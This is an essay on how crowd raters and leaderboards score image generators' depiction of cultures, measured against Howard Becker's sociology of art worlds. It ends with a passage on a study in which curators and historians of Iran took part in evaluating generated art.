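# Should Curators and Archivists Judge How Generative Models Depict Cultures? Becker's Art Worlds and Crowd Rating

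## How do crowd raters score the way generators depict cultures?

Image generators turn a written request, called a prompt, into a picture, and text generators such as chatbots answer prompts in prose. Companies and researchers evaluate both partly by showing the outputs to many people, mostly without training in art or history, and pooling their answers into a score. Online platforms or public websites recruit these people, called crowd raters, who usually work alone. Some of the scores concern cultural representation, meaning how an output depicts a group's people, objects, places and customs, and what the depiction implies about them. In a 2024 study concerned with the Persian Gulf, a team of Google researchers, artists and scholars drew on the American sociologist of art Howard Becker and argued that curators, archivists and art historians should also take part in this judging. Whether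 Becker's account supports that conclusion depends partly on what crowds already do well and what they miss.

Suppose someone asks a generator for a Persian carpet with a line of verse in its border. The picture has deep reds, a convincing pile and a neat central medallion, but the writing in the border only resembles Persian and spells nothing. Most people will not notice, though anyone who reads Persian will see it at once. A curator, who selects, researches and displays objects for a museum, might add that the medallion and the border belong to different weaving towns. An archivist, who preserves and catalogues records so that others can find and interpret them, might worry that the picture will enter a collection as a record of a real carpet.

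The carpet is invented, but researchers have found similar faults. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) tested image generators across ten countries. One prompt described families sharing dumplings at Chinese New Year, and raters from China complained that the food was baozi, which are filled buns. When the team made four pictures from the prompt, all four had this fault. Another prompt described visitors removing their shoes before entering a Hindu temple, but all four pictures showed people walking in with their shoes on.

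These tests are meant to measure a construct, cultural representation, but they produce a score, such as a win rate of 66% or an average of 3.8 out of 5. A precise score may still fail to measure the construct. For example, a thousand people who cannot read Persian will give a very stable estimate of how much they like the carpet in an image, whether or not the image represents the culture well. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, argue that crowd scoring in general has this problem because narrow numerical scales miss the social meaning of an image.

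### Prompts, instructions and raters

The choice of prompts determines which cultures the raters see. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2, a widely used program that predicts which of two images people will prefer. Wu and colleagues took their prompts from captions of ordinary photographs and from a database of requests that users had typed into an image generator. The users had narrow tastes, with about 15% of their prompts naming one illustrator, Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% naming the website ArtStation. Wu and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT remove the style words, so that a request for a Renaissance oil painting of the goddess Isis in the manner of two named illustrators became a request for a regal picture of Isis. This is fairer to generators whose training data lacked those names, but it also removes some of what an art historian would want to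 check.

The main public leaderboards handle prompts differently. On Arena, a website where visitors compare AI models, the visitors write their own prompts. Arena uses a language model to discard the roughly 15% that make no sense as image requests, and it sorts prompts into seven overlapping categories, including Art, which covers requests rooted in art history and traditional techniques. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses human-curated prompts, all in English. According to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the company spreads them evenly over ten uses, such as advertising and film, and nine capabilities, such as lighting and legible text. The list includes knowledge of real landmarks but not customs or heritage. Each month the company flags for retirement any prompt on which the higher-rated model wins no more often than chance. This is sensible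 for a ranking, but if all the leading generators garble Persian equally, a carpet prompt may stop separating them, and the company would then drop the prompt while the fault remained.

The instructions matter most when beauty and accuracy conflict. Wu and colleagues told raters to rank a cleaner, more attractive image above a distorted or blurred one, even if the worse-looking image matched the prompt better. In one of their examples, the prompt is for a cat with two horns, and a picture that gives the cat elf ears instead should beat one with severe structural faults. Raters were to rely on the prompt only when two images looked about equally good. Under that rule, a handsome carpet with nonsense script should beat an ugly one with real verse, even if the rater notices the nonsense. The guidelines also recommended searching online for unfamiliar content, which helps with a name but not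 much with nonsense script.

Artificial Analysis attaches short hints to each comparison, pointing raters to what the prompt is meant to test. Such hints could direct raters to a carpet's border but could not help them interpret it. Arena leaves the criterion almost entirely to visitors, asking them in *How It Works* to decide which answer best fits their needs.

Some crowd rating platforms let anyone vote, while others screen their raters. Arena lets any visitor vote. Artificial Analysis also began with public voting, and Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena* reports more than 45,000 preferences behind the first ranking. Artificial Analysis now counts only votes from screened private evaluators who have spent a minimum time with each image. Its published method mentions no test of cultural knowledge.

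Wu and colleagues hired 57 contractors instead of using an open crowd, 50 to rank images and seven to check the work. Each applicant first ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and the team hired 61% of applicants. Someone whose rankings differed from the checkers' could still get the job by explaining the choices well, since the team held that preference has no fixed standard. None of the 57 had specialised training in art appreciation. A test like this can screen out careless raters, but it does little to test whether a rater can tell baozi from dumplings.

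### From votes to a rank

Raters either choose between two images or score each one. On Arena and Artificial Analysis, they see two images made from the same prompt by two unnamed generators and pick one. Arena ignores any vote cast after the names appear. Choosing is easier than scoring, but if both images are bad, the choice doesn't record that. A score, often from 1 to 5, can show that every image failed. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a project that chose scores because its raters, who were community representatives, found it hard to compare one kind of misrepresentation with another. However, raters may use the scale differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 4.

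Researchers usually average scores. For choices, both leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every generator a strength, s, and ties the chance of winning to the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = exp(sA − sB) / (1 + exp(sA − sB))

Two generators with equal strengths are equally likely to win a vote. If their strengths differ by 1, the stronger one wins about 73% of the time. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, so it can use results against shared opponents to rank two generators that were rarely compared directly. The leaderboards then convert the strengths to a scale like chess's Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead conventionally means odds of ten to one. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, from the site now called Arena, describes this rescaling as purely cosmetic.

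The carpet example shows how this affects knowledge that few raters have. Suppose five of 100 raters read Persian, and all 100 compare the handsome carpet, whose script is gibberish, with a plainer one whose verse is real. The five readers always reject the handsome carpet, but 70% of the other 95 choose it. It still gets 66.5% of the votes, which the formula turns into a score gap of about 0.69. Without the readers, the gap would have been 0.85. Changing the number of readers gives the following results.

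| Raters who read Persian | Votes for the handsome carpet | Score gap | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.85 | 147 |
| 5% | 66.5% | 0.69 | 119 |
| 20% | 56% | 0.24 | 42 |
| About 29% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Readers would have to make up more than a quarter of the crowd before the gibberish stopped winning. If only three raters per image are drawn from the same population, the chance that none of them is a reader is about six in seven.

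The fault has even less effect on a general leaderboard. Suppose one prompt in fifty calls for Persian script, and the generator beats its rival 70% of the time on the rest. The readers' objections then lower its rating by roughly half an Elo point. The top generator's rating on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* is 1,195, with a margin of error of nine points either way, so nobody could detect the readers' votes from the ranking.

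The Bradley–Terry model's figure of 66.5% is a valid measure of which picture most people would rather have on a phone screen. For that purpose, the five readers are a minority with unusual requirements. It is a mistake to treat the same figure as a measure of how well the generator depicts Persian carpets, because the five readers had relevant information that the other 95 lacked, and pooling gave all 100 votes equal weight.

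Developers care about these ranks. Microsoft AI put its model's rank in the headline of a product announcement, *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). Arena also passes some of its visitors' feedback to developers, who can use it to improve their models. Small differences decide the order at the top. In the Art ranking that Arena (2026) showed on 29 November, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led with 1,422 points, four ahead of the next model. Because scores can be this close, Arena publishes a range of plausible ranks beside each position.

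### Training a program to vote

Human votes take time, so researchers also use them to train automatic scorers. Wu and colleagues built HPSv2 from CLIP, a model with one network that converts an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a sentence. When the image and sentence match, the two lists are similar, and the degree of similarity serves as a score. The researchers trained CLIP on pairs of images and the raters' choices between them. They converted the two images' scores into a predicted chance that raters would choose each one, using what is in effect the Bradley–Terry formula with images in place of generators. They then adjusted both networks until the predictions fitted the raters' choices as closely as they could.

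The dataset contained 798,090 choices covering 433,760 images. Most of the choices came from one rater ranking a group of four images, which yields six comparisons. On test images, HPSv2 picked the human favourite 83.3% of the time. Two individual raters agreed with each other 78.1% of the time, and one rater agreed with the averaged ranking of several people 85.0% of the time. So the program predicts a person's choice better than another person does, because it has learned the average taste. A scorer of this kind seems unlikely to do better on the carpet, because even perfect prediction of the average choice would reproduce the preference for gibberish and leave no record of the five dissenting votes.

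Average taste, or at least the images that express it, also changes over time. *HPSv3* (2025) tested the older program on a newer and broader collection of images. The older program predicted 65.3% of choices and its successor predicted 76.9%, where guessing would get 50%.

### Measuring agreement

A few measures of rater agreement recur in this literature. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Two people who each approve 70% of images at random will agree on 58% of them, since both will approve 49% and both will reject 9%. If two raters with the same approval rates actually agree on 79%, which is halfway between 58% and 100%, kappa is 0.5. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Weighted kappa treats a 1 against a 5 as a greater disagreement than a 4 against a 5. Krippendorff's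 alpha is similar and also handles missing answers.

Kendall's tau compares two orderings, for example a person's and a program's ranking of the same images. It is the number of image pairs that both orderings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four images make six pairs, so if two orderings agree on five of them, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed orderings to 1 for identical ones. Spearman's correlation has the same range but compares the positions of items in the two lists.

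Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical analysis of how developers use human feedback to train language models, explains when researchers can reasonably read high agreement among raters as quality and low agreement as noise. Agreement is a fair check if the raters are all applying one standard, such as a matter of fact. If they stand in for a population with varied views, their disagreement is part of what the researcher set out to record. The carpet raises both kinds of question. Whether the script spells anything is a matter of fact, but Iranians will differ on whether a museum gift shop's idea of Persia is a good way to depict them. Even on factual questions, agreement doesn't prove the raters right, because they may share a blind spot.

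### Recruiting raters from the country depicted

An obvious fix is to recruit raters who know the culture, and several recent benchmarks do this by nationality. *CulturalFrames* is among the most detailed. Nayak and colleagues began with the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource based on community interviews and checked by cultural experts. They used a language model to turn statements from the Atlas into short prompts about greetings, etiquette, family life, religion and important dates. Three people from the relevant country reviewed each prompt, and the team kept it only if at least two of them recognised the scene and found it in keeping with their values. Specialists of a sort therefore shaped the test through the Atlas, but none of them rated the images.

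The result was 983 prompts and 3,637 images from four generators. The team recruited 390 raters through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants, at $10 to $15 an hour. Raters had to be nationals who were born in the country, had spent most of their childhood there and still lived there, though the team relaxed the residence rule for China to find enough people. Three raters scored each image 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it matched the prompt. Anyone who gave less than 1 had to say whether the image missed something explicit (stated in the prompt) or implicit (unstated, but expected by anyone who knows the custom). For example, an image of a Hindu wedding without a priest or a sacred fire misses something implicit. Raters also flagged stereotypes, judged image quality and gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

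Crowd raters found fault 44% of the time. They cited an explicit failure in 68% of those unsatisfactory ratings and an implicit one in 49%, sometimes citing both. Raters from Japan and Iran complained mainly about implicit matters such as missing rituals, dress or setting, which outsiders are least equipped to see. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two thirds of the comments concerned plain mismatches with the prompt, many of which a careful outsider could probably have caught.

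Overall scores correlated more strongly with how well the image matched the prompt (a Spearman correlation of 0.68) than with image quality (0.45). Nayak and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which raters chose between images side by side and image quality often mattered most. The studies differ in several ways, so it is unclear whether the new raters, questions or format made the difference. Still, the contrast suggests that people do not always prioritize image quality the way they do in ordinary preference data.

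Agreement between raters was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32 for the match to the prompt, 0.28 for image quality and 0.36 for the overall score. Agreement was no better on the whole in two similar country-based benchmarks, CUBE and CultDiff. CUBE's alphas for the match to the prompt ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 depending on the country. Nayak and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the task being subjective, and some of their examples support this. Two Chinese raters agreed that an image meant to show the porridge eaten at the Laba Festival did not show Laba porridge, but they differed over how much this mattered, and one gave it 0 and the other 0.5.

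Other examples seem to reflect gaps in knowledge more than taste. For a picture of Sikh children learning scripture in an Indian classroom, one rater objected that the children looked foreign, and another that Sikh girls do not wear turbans, though some do. Being Indian does not make a person an authority on Sikh practice, and the panel of 32 raters for all of India may not have included a Sikh. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as a culture can hide minorities and diasporas. In Chile, scores also differed by age, with raters aged 18 to 24 giving an average of 0.77 for the match to the prompt and those over 45 giving 0.45. The carpet problem can recur inside a national panel when the few who know a custom are outvoted by compatriots who do not.

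Automatic scorers agreed only loosely with these raters. On the match to the prompt, the best of them, UnifiedReward, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.31 with the human ratings. VIEScore, which asks a large vision-and-language model for a score and a reason, reached 0.30. Both were not far below the correlation among the human raters themselves, which was also low, at 0.38. VIEScore's reasons were further from the raters' than its scores were. The team had four language models grade how well its explanations matched the complaints people had made, and the average was 2.19 out of 5. Giving VIEScore the human raters' guidelines raised this to 2.37. HPSv2 did relatively poorly on the overall score, which Nayak and colleagues attribute to the limited range of people and prompts behind it.

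The failure rates are already dated. The four generators in *CulturalFrames* placed between 58th and 85th of 88 in Arena's Art ranking of November 2026, so the 44% failure rate describes the technology of early 2025. The findings about raters should last longer, since raters won't know more about subjects such as Laba porridge just because the images improve.

### What the crowd is good for

Crowds are fast and cheap, and no museum department could match their volume. Wu and colleagues gathered their 798,090 choices in under twelve weeks. LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) listed 3,846,390 votes by mid-December of that year. Artificial Analysis had at least 13,000 votes on each of two new OpenAI generators within a month of listing them. At that scale, a researcher can detect small differences between models, compare results by category and repeat the exercise whenever a new model appears.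 Crowds also provide direct evidence of what ordinary users like, which specialists cannot. Most people who ask for a picture of a carpet are not carpet scholars, so a generator that pleased only scholars would fail most of its users.

Spotting the gibberish script takes someone who reads Persian, and *CulturalFrames* found 28 raters born and raised in Iran through an ordinary recruitment website, so that error alone doesn't make a case for curators either. The medallion and border from different weaving towns make a better case, because most Iranians would miss that mismatch too.

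## How does Becker explain the making and valuing of art?

The sociologist Howard Becker (1928–2023) began playing piano in bars and strip clubs in his teens. In *Making it up as you go along*, he recalls learning from this experience that works of art are shaped by the coordinated efforts of many people, most of whom nobody calls artists. He set out the idea in a 1974 article and developed it in a book, *Art Worlds* (1982).

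Becker defined an art world as the network of people who cooperate, guided by shared conventions, to produce the works they call art. He acknowledged that this definition is circular. He wanted ideas that would help researchers decide what to look for, not a complete theory of art.

### Everyone a concert needs

In *Art as Collective Action*, Becker (1974) starts with what has to happen before an orchestra can give a concert. People have to invent, build and maintain the instruments and devise a notation. A composer has to write in that notation, and players have to learn to turn the notes into sound. Other people find rehearsal rooms, place advertisements and sell tickets. The concert also needs an audience that can make some sense of what it hears. A painting requires much the same, with materials in place of instruments and an exhibition in place of the performance.

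By 1982 Becker had sorted the work that art involves into seven kinds, which Van Maanen (2009) sets out in *How to Study Art Worlds*. People have the idea for an artwork, carry it out, make the materials, distribute the result, respond to it, and supply a rationale for doing any of this. The seventh kind, "support", covers everything else, such as sweeping the stage or bringing coffee. To find out whether someone contributes, Becker suggested imagining the artwork without them. In Pessin and Becker's *A Dialogue on the Ideas of "World" and "Field"* (2006), he applies this test to a film crew's caterers. If nobody feeds the crew on set, they go elsewhere and take longer, costs rise, and the producers may have to cut something that would have been on the screen.

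Becker sees a cooperative link wherever an artist depends on someone else, and each link limits what the artist can do. A sculptor he knew had the chance to work with master printers who made lithographs, prints taken from an inked stone. The sculptor knew little about the technique and drew large areas of solid colour, thinking this would make the printers' job easier. But a large area needs more than one pass of the ink roller, and the passes can leave visible marks. When the sculptor heard this, he wanted to use the marks in his design. The printers refused because their shop let no print with roller marks leave, and other printers would take the marks as a sign of bad workmanship.

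The sculptor could have trained other printers, learned to print or tried to persuade these ones, but all of that takes time and money. Most artists therefore make work that the people around them are already prepared to help with. They make sculptures that fit through museum doors and write plays of a reasonable length.

People in an art world usually regard a few of the necessary jobs as artistic, requiring a rare gift, and the rest as craft or business. Becker called the people who do the rest support personnel. He argued that this division rests on agreement, since nothing in the work itself determines where the line goes. Western poets leave the lettering to a printer, while in East Asian calligraphy the writing is part of the poem. Rock musicians look down on groups that play other people's songs, but violinists lose no respect for playing concertos they didn't write. The division can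 also change over time. Recording engineers gained some standing as artists when new equipment gave musicians new effects to work with, and lost it once any competent engineer could produce those effects. When Marcel Duchamp drew a moustache on a reproduction of the Mona Lisa and signed it, he in effect made Leonardo da Vinci one of his support personnel.

Van Maanen finds a tension in Becker's account, because Becker wanted to treat everyone in the network as equally important yet described the artist's contribution as the one without which the work would not be art. Van Maanen thinks the problem needs a philosophical account of what an artistic act is. Becker could reply that he is only reporting how the participants single out the artist. That seems fair, but it doesn't explain why so many art worlds call whoever had the idea the artist.

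### What conventions do

Musicians rarely meet before each performance to decide which notes to use, which instruments should make them and how long a piece should last, because custom has already settled most of this. Becker called these customary agreements conventions. They allow dance musicians who have never met to play together all night. One of them names "Sunny Side of the Street", gives the key and counts four beats, and everyone knows the melody, the harmony and the speed.

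Audiences need conventions as well. A listener who knows the scale expects certain notes to follow others, so a composer can create tension by delaying them. Conventions also change and can lose their effect. String players once rarely used vibrato, a slight wavering of pitch, and its rarity was part of the reason it moved people. As more players used it to move audiences, it became the normal sound, and composers such as Bartók could then get the old effect by asking for no vibrato.

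Becker took the idea of conventions from scholars of the arts, including Leonard Meyer on music and Ernst Gombrich on painting. By 1982 he was also citing the philosopher David Lewis, a debt that Kirchberg and Zembylas (2025) note in *Art Worlds as Collectives*. Lewis had used conventions to explain how speakers of a language understand one another without explicitly agreeing on what words mean. His conventions solve problems in which people mainly need to do the same thing, such as driving on the same side of the road. The fit with Becker is imperfect because drivers don't much care which side is chosen, while musicians and printers have careers that depend on which convention is adopted.

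Conventions are hard to change one at a time because people build them into instruments, training and buildings. The American composer Harry Partch divided the octave into 43 tones instead of the usual twelve. His music was hard or impossible to play on ordinary instruments, so he had to invent new ones. Nobody knew how to play them, and ordinary notation could not record the notes.

Typically a university would invite Partch for a year. In the autumn he recruited students and supervised them as they built the instruments. In the winter they learned to play the instruments and read his notation, and in the spring they rehearsed. After seven or eight months they had two hours of music. Trained symphonic players could have prepared a standard program of the same length in eight to ten hours of rehearsal. Becker treats the difference as a measure of how strongly the usual system constrains composers.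 The comparison leaves out the years that symphonic players had spent learning their instruments, but this supports his point, because composers who follow the conventions can draw on work that others have already done.

Charles Ives, another American composer, faced different consequences. New York musicians told him that his music was unplayable. He accepted their verdict and kept writing it, bitter but also feeling free. If nobody was going to perform a piece, he didn't have to finish it or keep it within what an orchestra could afford, so he wrote his Fourth Symphony for three orchestras. When the pianist John Kirkpatrick gave the first performance of his *Concord Sonata*, Ives would not confirm that the reading was correct, because then he would have had to stop changing the piece.

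Because of such cases, Becker accepted that artists can work without a network's cooperation, but their work will be different and will probably reach fewer people.

### Value and rank

People who commission, exhibit, insure and buy works need some agreement about which ones are worth the effort. Becker traces artistic value to this agreement, writing that each network "creates value by the agreement of its members as to what is valuable". If members of an art world do not agree on a work's worth, their separate opinions give them no basis for acting together, and in that sense the work has no value yet.

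In *Art Worlds*, Becker points out that experienced members of an art world tend to reach the same verdicts even when their tastes differ, so not just anyone can make something valuable by announcing it. Jazz players who dislike each other's styles can agree on whether a performance swings, and theatre people can agree on whether a scene works. He compares them to doctors who examine the same findings and arrive at similar diagnoses. The comparison explains why trained judges are consistent, but it may slightly overstate their reliability. Doctors who agree can still be wrong, because the patient either has the disease or doesn't, whereas Becker gives no similar check on whether a performance really swings.

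The agreed standards can change quickly. In the early 1930s, jazz players and critics all believed that electrical instruments could not produce real music. Charlie Christian then played the electric guitar so well that they revised the rule.

More often people resist, and Becker explained why they get so angry. People who work within a convention come to see it as natural and proper, so a new way of working strikes them as ugly or even immoral. They may also have a position to lose. In his example, a dancer has mastered classical ballet in a world organised around it. The best companies want her, choreographers make dances that suit her, and audiences love her. Anyone who wins acceptance for a different kind of dance attacks both her taste and her rank. Becker thought such aesthetic outrage often expresses the anger of people who stand to lose materially.

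The same goes for people who make no art themselves. Some artists make earthworks, huge sculptures in the landscape, perhaps by driving a bulldozer across a square mile of pasture. No collector can take an earthwork home and no museum can house it, although a patron can pay for one and receive signed plans or photographs. If earthworks became an important form, museum staff would lose the power to choose which works the public sees, and with it much of their influence over artists' careers. Dealers, collectors and artists who make portable work would also lose something. Becker argues that curators who judge a new form of art may have a stake in whether it succeeds, though this alone doesn't make their judgement wrong.

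Standards also depend on how much space there is to show work. In 1975 Bill Arnold organised *The Bus Show*, which was to fill the advertising spaces of 500 New York buses with excellent contemporary photographs. At 17 to a bus, he needed 8,500 photographs. A museum that wanted to show the best work of the day would have hung one or two hundred. Even if everyone could rank all photographs from best to worst, the ranking would not determine where excellence stops. Becker argues that art worlds tend to set the cutoff roughly where the wall space runs out, and Arnold's plan shocked photographers because it implied a very different cutoff.

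### Gatekeepers and reputations

Kirchberg and Zembylas use the word gatekeepers for people who can let a work through to the next stage of production, display or sale, or stop it. Becker describes such people throughout *Art Worlds*, though he does not use the word gatekeeping. Victorian publishers asked novelists to change their plots, and insisted on formats that would earn the most from lending libraries. Museum directors could help decide whether photography was an art by showing photographs or refusing to. They could also decide what sort of art it was by hanging photographs in the main galleries beside the paintings or in a less prestigious room of their own.

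Artists negotiate with gatekeepers, persuade them or go round them, and also make choices by anticipating how others will react. Becker used the word "editing" for all the choices that shape a work, whoever makes them. The word came from photography, which he took up in 1970. He saw that photographers shot many frames of the same scene and then picked one, and he realised that publishers, curators and film editors made similar choices about other people's work. He could therefore write that the art world, more than the individual artist, makes the work.

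Critics judge works and explain their judgements. This creates reputations, which dealers and audiences consider when they decide what to support, and their support affects whether the artist can afford to continue. The process can miss good work for practical reasons. *The Bus Show* could hardly build a photographer's reputation, because nobody knew where the bus with a given photographer's work was, so critics could not go and review it.

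Old reputations can rise too. Drawing on Raymonde Moulin's study of the French art market, Becker describes how dealers run out of works by famous painters as museums acquire them, and so become interested in those painters' lesser-known friends. Art historians have little left to discover about the great names and also turn to neglected ones. Their research gives authority to the works that dealers can still buy, without either group needing to plan it.

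Becker divided audiences into three groups by how much they know about an art. Most people know what anyone raised in the society knows, and they support the most popular forms. Serious audience members know the art's history and styles and notice what an artist is doing with them. Current and former art students also know the technical problems, and they tend to be the most forgiving of experiments. Becker thought they filter new work first, and the other groups learn from them what might be worth their time.

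### Artists outside the network

Becker sorted artists by their relation to an art world, without ranking their talent. Integrated professionals know its conventions and work comfortably within them. Mavericks, such as Ives, have learned the conventions but find them too confining. Folk artists make things as part of ordinary community life, such as quilts for the household, and may not think of them as art. Naive artists have little or no training or contact with any art world.

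Simon Rodia was a naive artist and a difficult case for Becker's theory. He emigrated from Italy as a boy, worked as a miner and tile maker, and himself built the tall structures now called the Watts Towers, in Los Angeles. He belonged to no art world and had no artistic training. He compared himself with Antoni Gaudí, the architect of the Sagrada Família in Barcelona, only after people asked about his influences and he looked up some artists. Critics and architects eventually recognised the towers as art, which helped save them from demolition.

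Kirchberg and Zembylas report that the case made Becker reconsider his claim that art is collective. They defend him by arguing that the towers became art only when a curator gave them that status, so other people were still needed. This defence is stronger for the valuing of art than for its making. Rodia needed others for his towers to be recognised as art, but he built them without the kind of network Becker describes, and they would have been the same towers if no curator had seen them. He did use cement that other people made, but if that counts as cooperation, almost any human activity is collective and we learn little about art from the claim. Becker's weaker claim, that an artist can work without cooperation but at a disadvantage, fits Rodia well, because without recognition he could have lost the towers.

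### Observing who decides

Becker's refusal to judge art himself was part of his method. He wrote in *Art Worlds* that sociologists need only observe whom the members of an art world treat as entitled to call things art, without deciding who is entitled. Members treat people this way when they act as though something is art once those people have called it art.

The question came from philosophy. In 1964 Arthur Danto asked what makes one of Andy Warhol's Brillo boxes art when an ordinary box that looks just like it is not. He answered that the difference lies in something nobody can see in the object, "an atmosphere of artistic theory, a knowledge of the history of art", which he called an artworld. George Dickie then proposed that a work of art is an artefact that someone acting for the artworld has given the status of a candidate for appreciation. Critics asked whether a zookeeper who considered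 himself a member of the artworld could turn his elephant into a work of art.

Becker thought everyone knows the answer because everyone knows roughly how art worlds are organised. Nobody in the art world would act on the zookeeper's word. Real cases are less clear because people disagree about which curators and critics deserve a hearing, and they may defer to a critic one year and ignore him the next. Becker concluded that being art is a matter of degree, which depends on how widely people accept both the work and those who vouch for it.

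Becker also applied an idea from his earlier research to art. In *Outsiders* (1963), he had argued that "deviant behavior is behavior that people so label", a view known as labelling theory. Researchers who take this view study who applies the label and what happens to the people who receive it, without first deciding whether they deserve it.

Becker listed everyone who might contribute to a work, including ticket sellers and parking attendants, and then looked for signs of trouble among them. Complaints were especially useful to him, since people complain when someone breaks a rule they took for granted. He found many in memoirs and trade histories, such as film composers' grievances about producers who knew nothing about music.

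Becker wrote in 1974 that none of his examples counted as evidence for the theory. He chose them from as many arts as he could to illustrate what is possible, so they can't show how often printers overrule artists or curators protect their own position. He also held that researchers could study any event, not only art, by looking for the network of people who made it happen.

### Unequal positions

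The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu offered the best-known alternative. He described the arts as a field, by analogy with a magnetic field, in which people hold better or worse positions and struggle to improve them. Their chances depend on their capital, which for Bourdieu includes money, connections, education and prestige. Politika, an online encyclopaedia, summarises the theory as holding that people's relative positions exist independently of their interactions. A painter in a small town may never meet a curator from a leading museum, yet the curator's position still affects how far the painter can go. A researcher who studies only who works with whom could miss this effect.

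In the dialogue with Pessin, Becker objects that Bourdieu treats people like particles and assumes that whatever one person gains, another loses. Becker argues that artists who find a field closed can start another one. Similarly, he says that because the United States has about 20,000 sociologists, at least ten times as many as France, a sociologist with an unpopular idea there can usually find enough allies to start an association and a journal. *Art Worlds* gives the example of the Cowboy Artists of America, whose paintings sold at rising prices through their own galleries while critics in the East ignored them. Becker adds that a researcher can ask who dominates whom as one question among others, while Bourdieu's followers tend to ask little else.

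Becker's answer is convincing for large, rich countries with many places to show work, but it is weaker as a general rule, and some of the evidence against it is his own. He says in *Art Worlds* that anyone founding a new art world must find new staff, venues and standards of judgement, as well as money that has not already gone to existing art worlds. He adds that many more people have tried and failed than have succeeded. Starting a new art world is easiest for those who already have resources, which is close to what Bourdieu would expect.

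Nathalie Heinich, also a French sociologist, complained that Becker was too egalitarian and neglected the hierarchy of artistic values, the struggle for recognition, and what people experience in front of a work that seems unique. Crane (2001), in *Art Events vs. Art Worlds*, replies that the two sociologists are closer than Heinich admits. Heinich compares how artists, specialists and the public react to controversial art, and Becker compares serious audiences with occasional ones. Both attribute much of the public's hostility to broken conventions, and both refuse to judge the works. Crane's reply deals well with their methods. On hierarchy, the ballet and earthworks examples show that Becker noticed rank and what people do to keep it, though he declined to say who deserves it. Heinich's complaint about experience is harder to answer, because Becker explains much more about how a painting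 comes to be exhibited than about why someone might look at it for an hour.

Another objection comes from Schinkel (2010), whose *The autopoiesis of the artworld after the end of art* draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory of art as a system of communication that runs by its own rules. Schinkel argued that much of the communication that shapes art comes from gatekeepers, including theorists, critics, dealers and curators, who need not belong to any local circle of artists. Kirchberg and Zembylas apply this criticism to Becker too. If outsiders decide what a work is worth, studying the people who made it together will not explain its value.

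Becker's definition of an art world answers the objection as worded. He counts anyone who contributes to a work or its reception as a member, and he considers the boundary only a convenience for the researcher, so a curator in another city is a member too. But if everyone with influence is a member by definition, membership doesn't show how much influence a person has. A researcher would still have to find out whether the curator matters more than the painter's friends.

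Becker's account is weakest on power. Kirchberg and Zembylas, in *A Comparative Discussion of the Theories of Becker, Bourdieu and Luhmann*, observe that *Art Worlds* contains little about it and that Becker does not treat gender as an important category. They also note the sociologist Peter Martin's defence that nothing in the approach rules out studying power and coercion. The book contains material for such a study. Becker reports that many artists reject museum officials as judges, citing substantial evidence that these officials represent the rich and powerful of their communities. His method requires him to leave the dispute unresolved, and he does not try to explain when the officials prevail.

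This gap affects what a researcher can infer from agreement. Becker told Pessin that conventions often contain an element of force, and that people agree to unfair arrangements when they have no better option. Every artist in a city might accept one curator's verdicts because they trust her judgment, or because she runs the only gallery.

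## What did curators and historians add when they took part in an evaluation?

In the Persian Gulf study, *Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World* (2024), a curator and two historians helped evaluate image generators. Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues followed Becker in looking beyond the artist and the finished work. They recruited specialist intermediaries, professionals who stand between works and their public, and hoped to simulate in advance how an art world would receive generated art. They presented the study in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

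### Two workshops and the weeks between them

The team found three artists and three commentators through professional contacts. The artists worked in graphic art, video, sculpture, architecture and design, and already used digital tools. Two were Iranian, and the third was a landscape scholar from Iran's Armenian minority. The commentators were the Iran curator of a major British museum, a specialist in Iranian art history and media, and a scholar trained in the architecture and history of the Islamic world. Most of this expertise concerned Iran, so the study offers little evidence about the Arab countries across the Gulf.

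Before the first workshop, everyone recorded a video about their work and watched the others' videos. At the workshop, they discussed how earlier technologies had entered art, and then artists and commentators talked one to one about what the artists might make. The artists spent the next several weeks making images and other media about identities that mainstream media have seldom shown. They could use any tool, and their choices included Midjourney, DALL-E, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The team encouraged them to try both prompts and fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of pictures. The artists kept logs of their process, recorded reflections and could discuss their projects with the commentators during office hours. In the second workshop, the whole group discussed the images, how the artists had made them and how the images fit into the history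 of the region's art.

The commentators therefore joined much earlier than crowd raters do and could influence what the artists asked the generators for. Qadri and colleagues describe two strands of conversation in detail, and the artists changed their plans in both.

### Pictures of Iranian women

Artist-3 (the team identifies participants only by number or role) wanted to create a female Iranian character. The artist and the curator discussed how poorly existing sources represented Iranian women, including museum datasets and paintings from the Qajar dynasty, which ruled until 1925. Artist-3 then made three models. The first drew on Instagram photographs of Iranian women today. They considered whom such a source leaves out, since social media may favour people who meet certain norms. To balance it, the artist based the second model on old photographs from the Qajar Women's World Archive,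 which presents the period from women's perspective. The third drew on traditional Iranian paintings. Artist-3 linked the models in a loop, and the finished character combined all three.

The curator called the Qajar collection a "counter archive", which suggests a collection that preserves what official ones omit. The team does not report whether the curator or the artist proposed using it, and the artist may have known it already. The curator's clearer contribution was to reason with the artist about what a collection leaves out, as curators and archivists routinely do. Scoring a single picture doesn't call for this reasoning, because the picture can be faultless even when the collection behind it excludes most of the women that collection supposedly represents.

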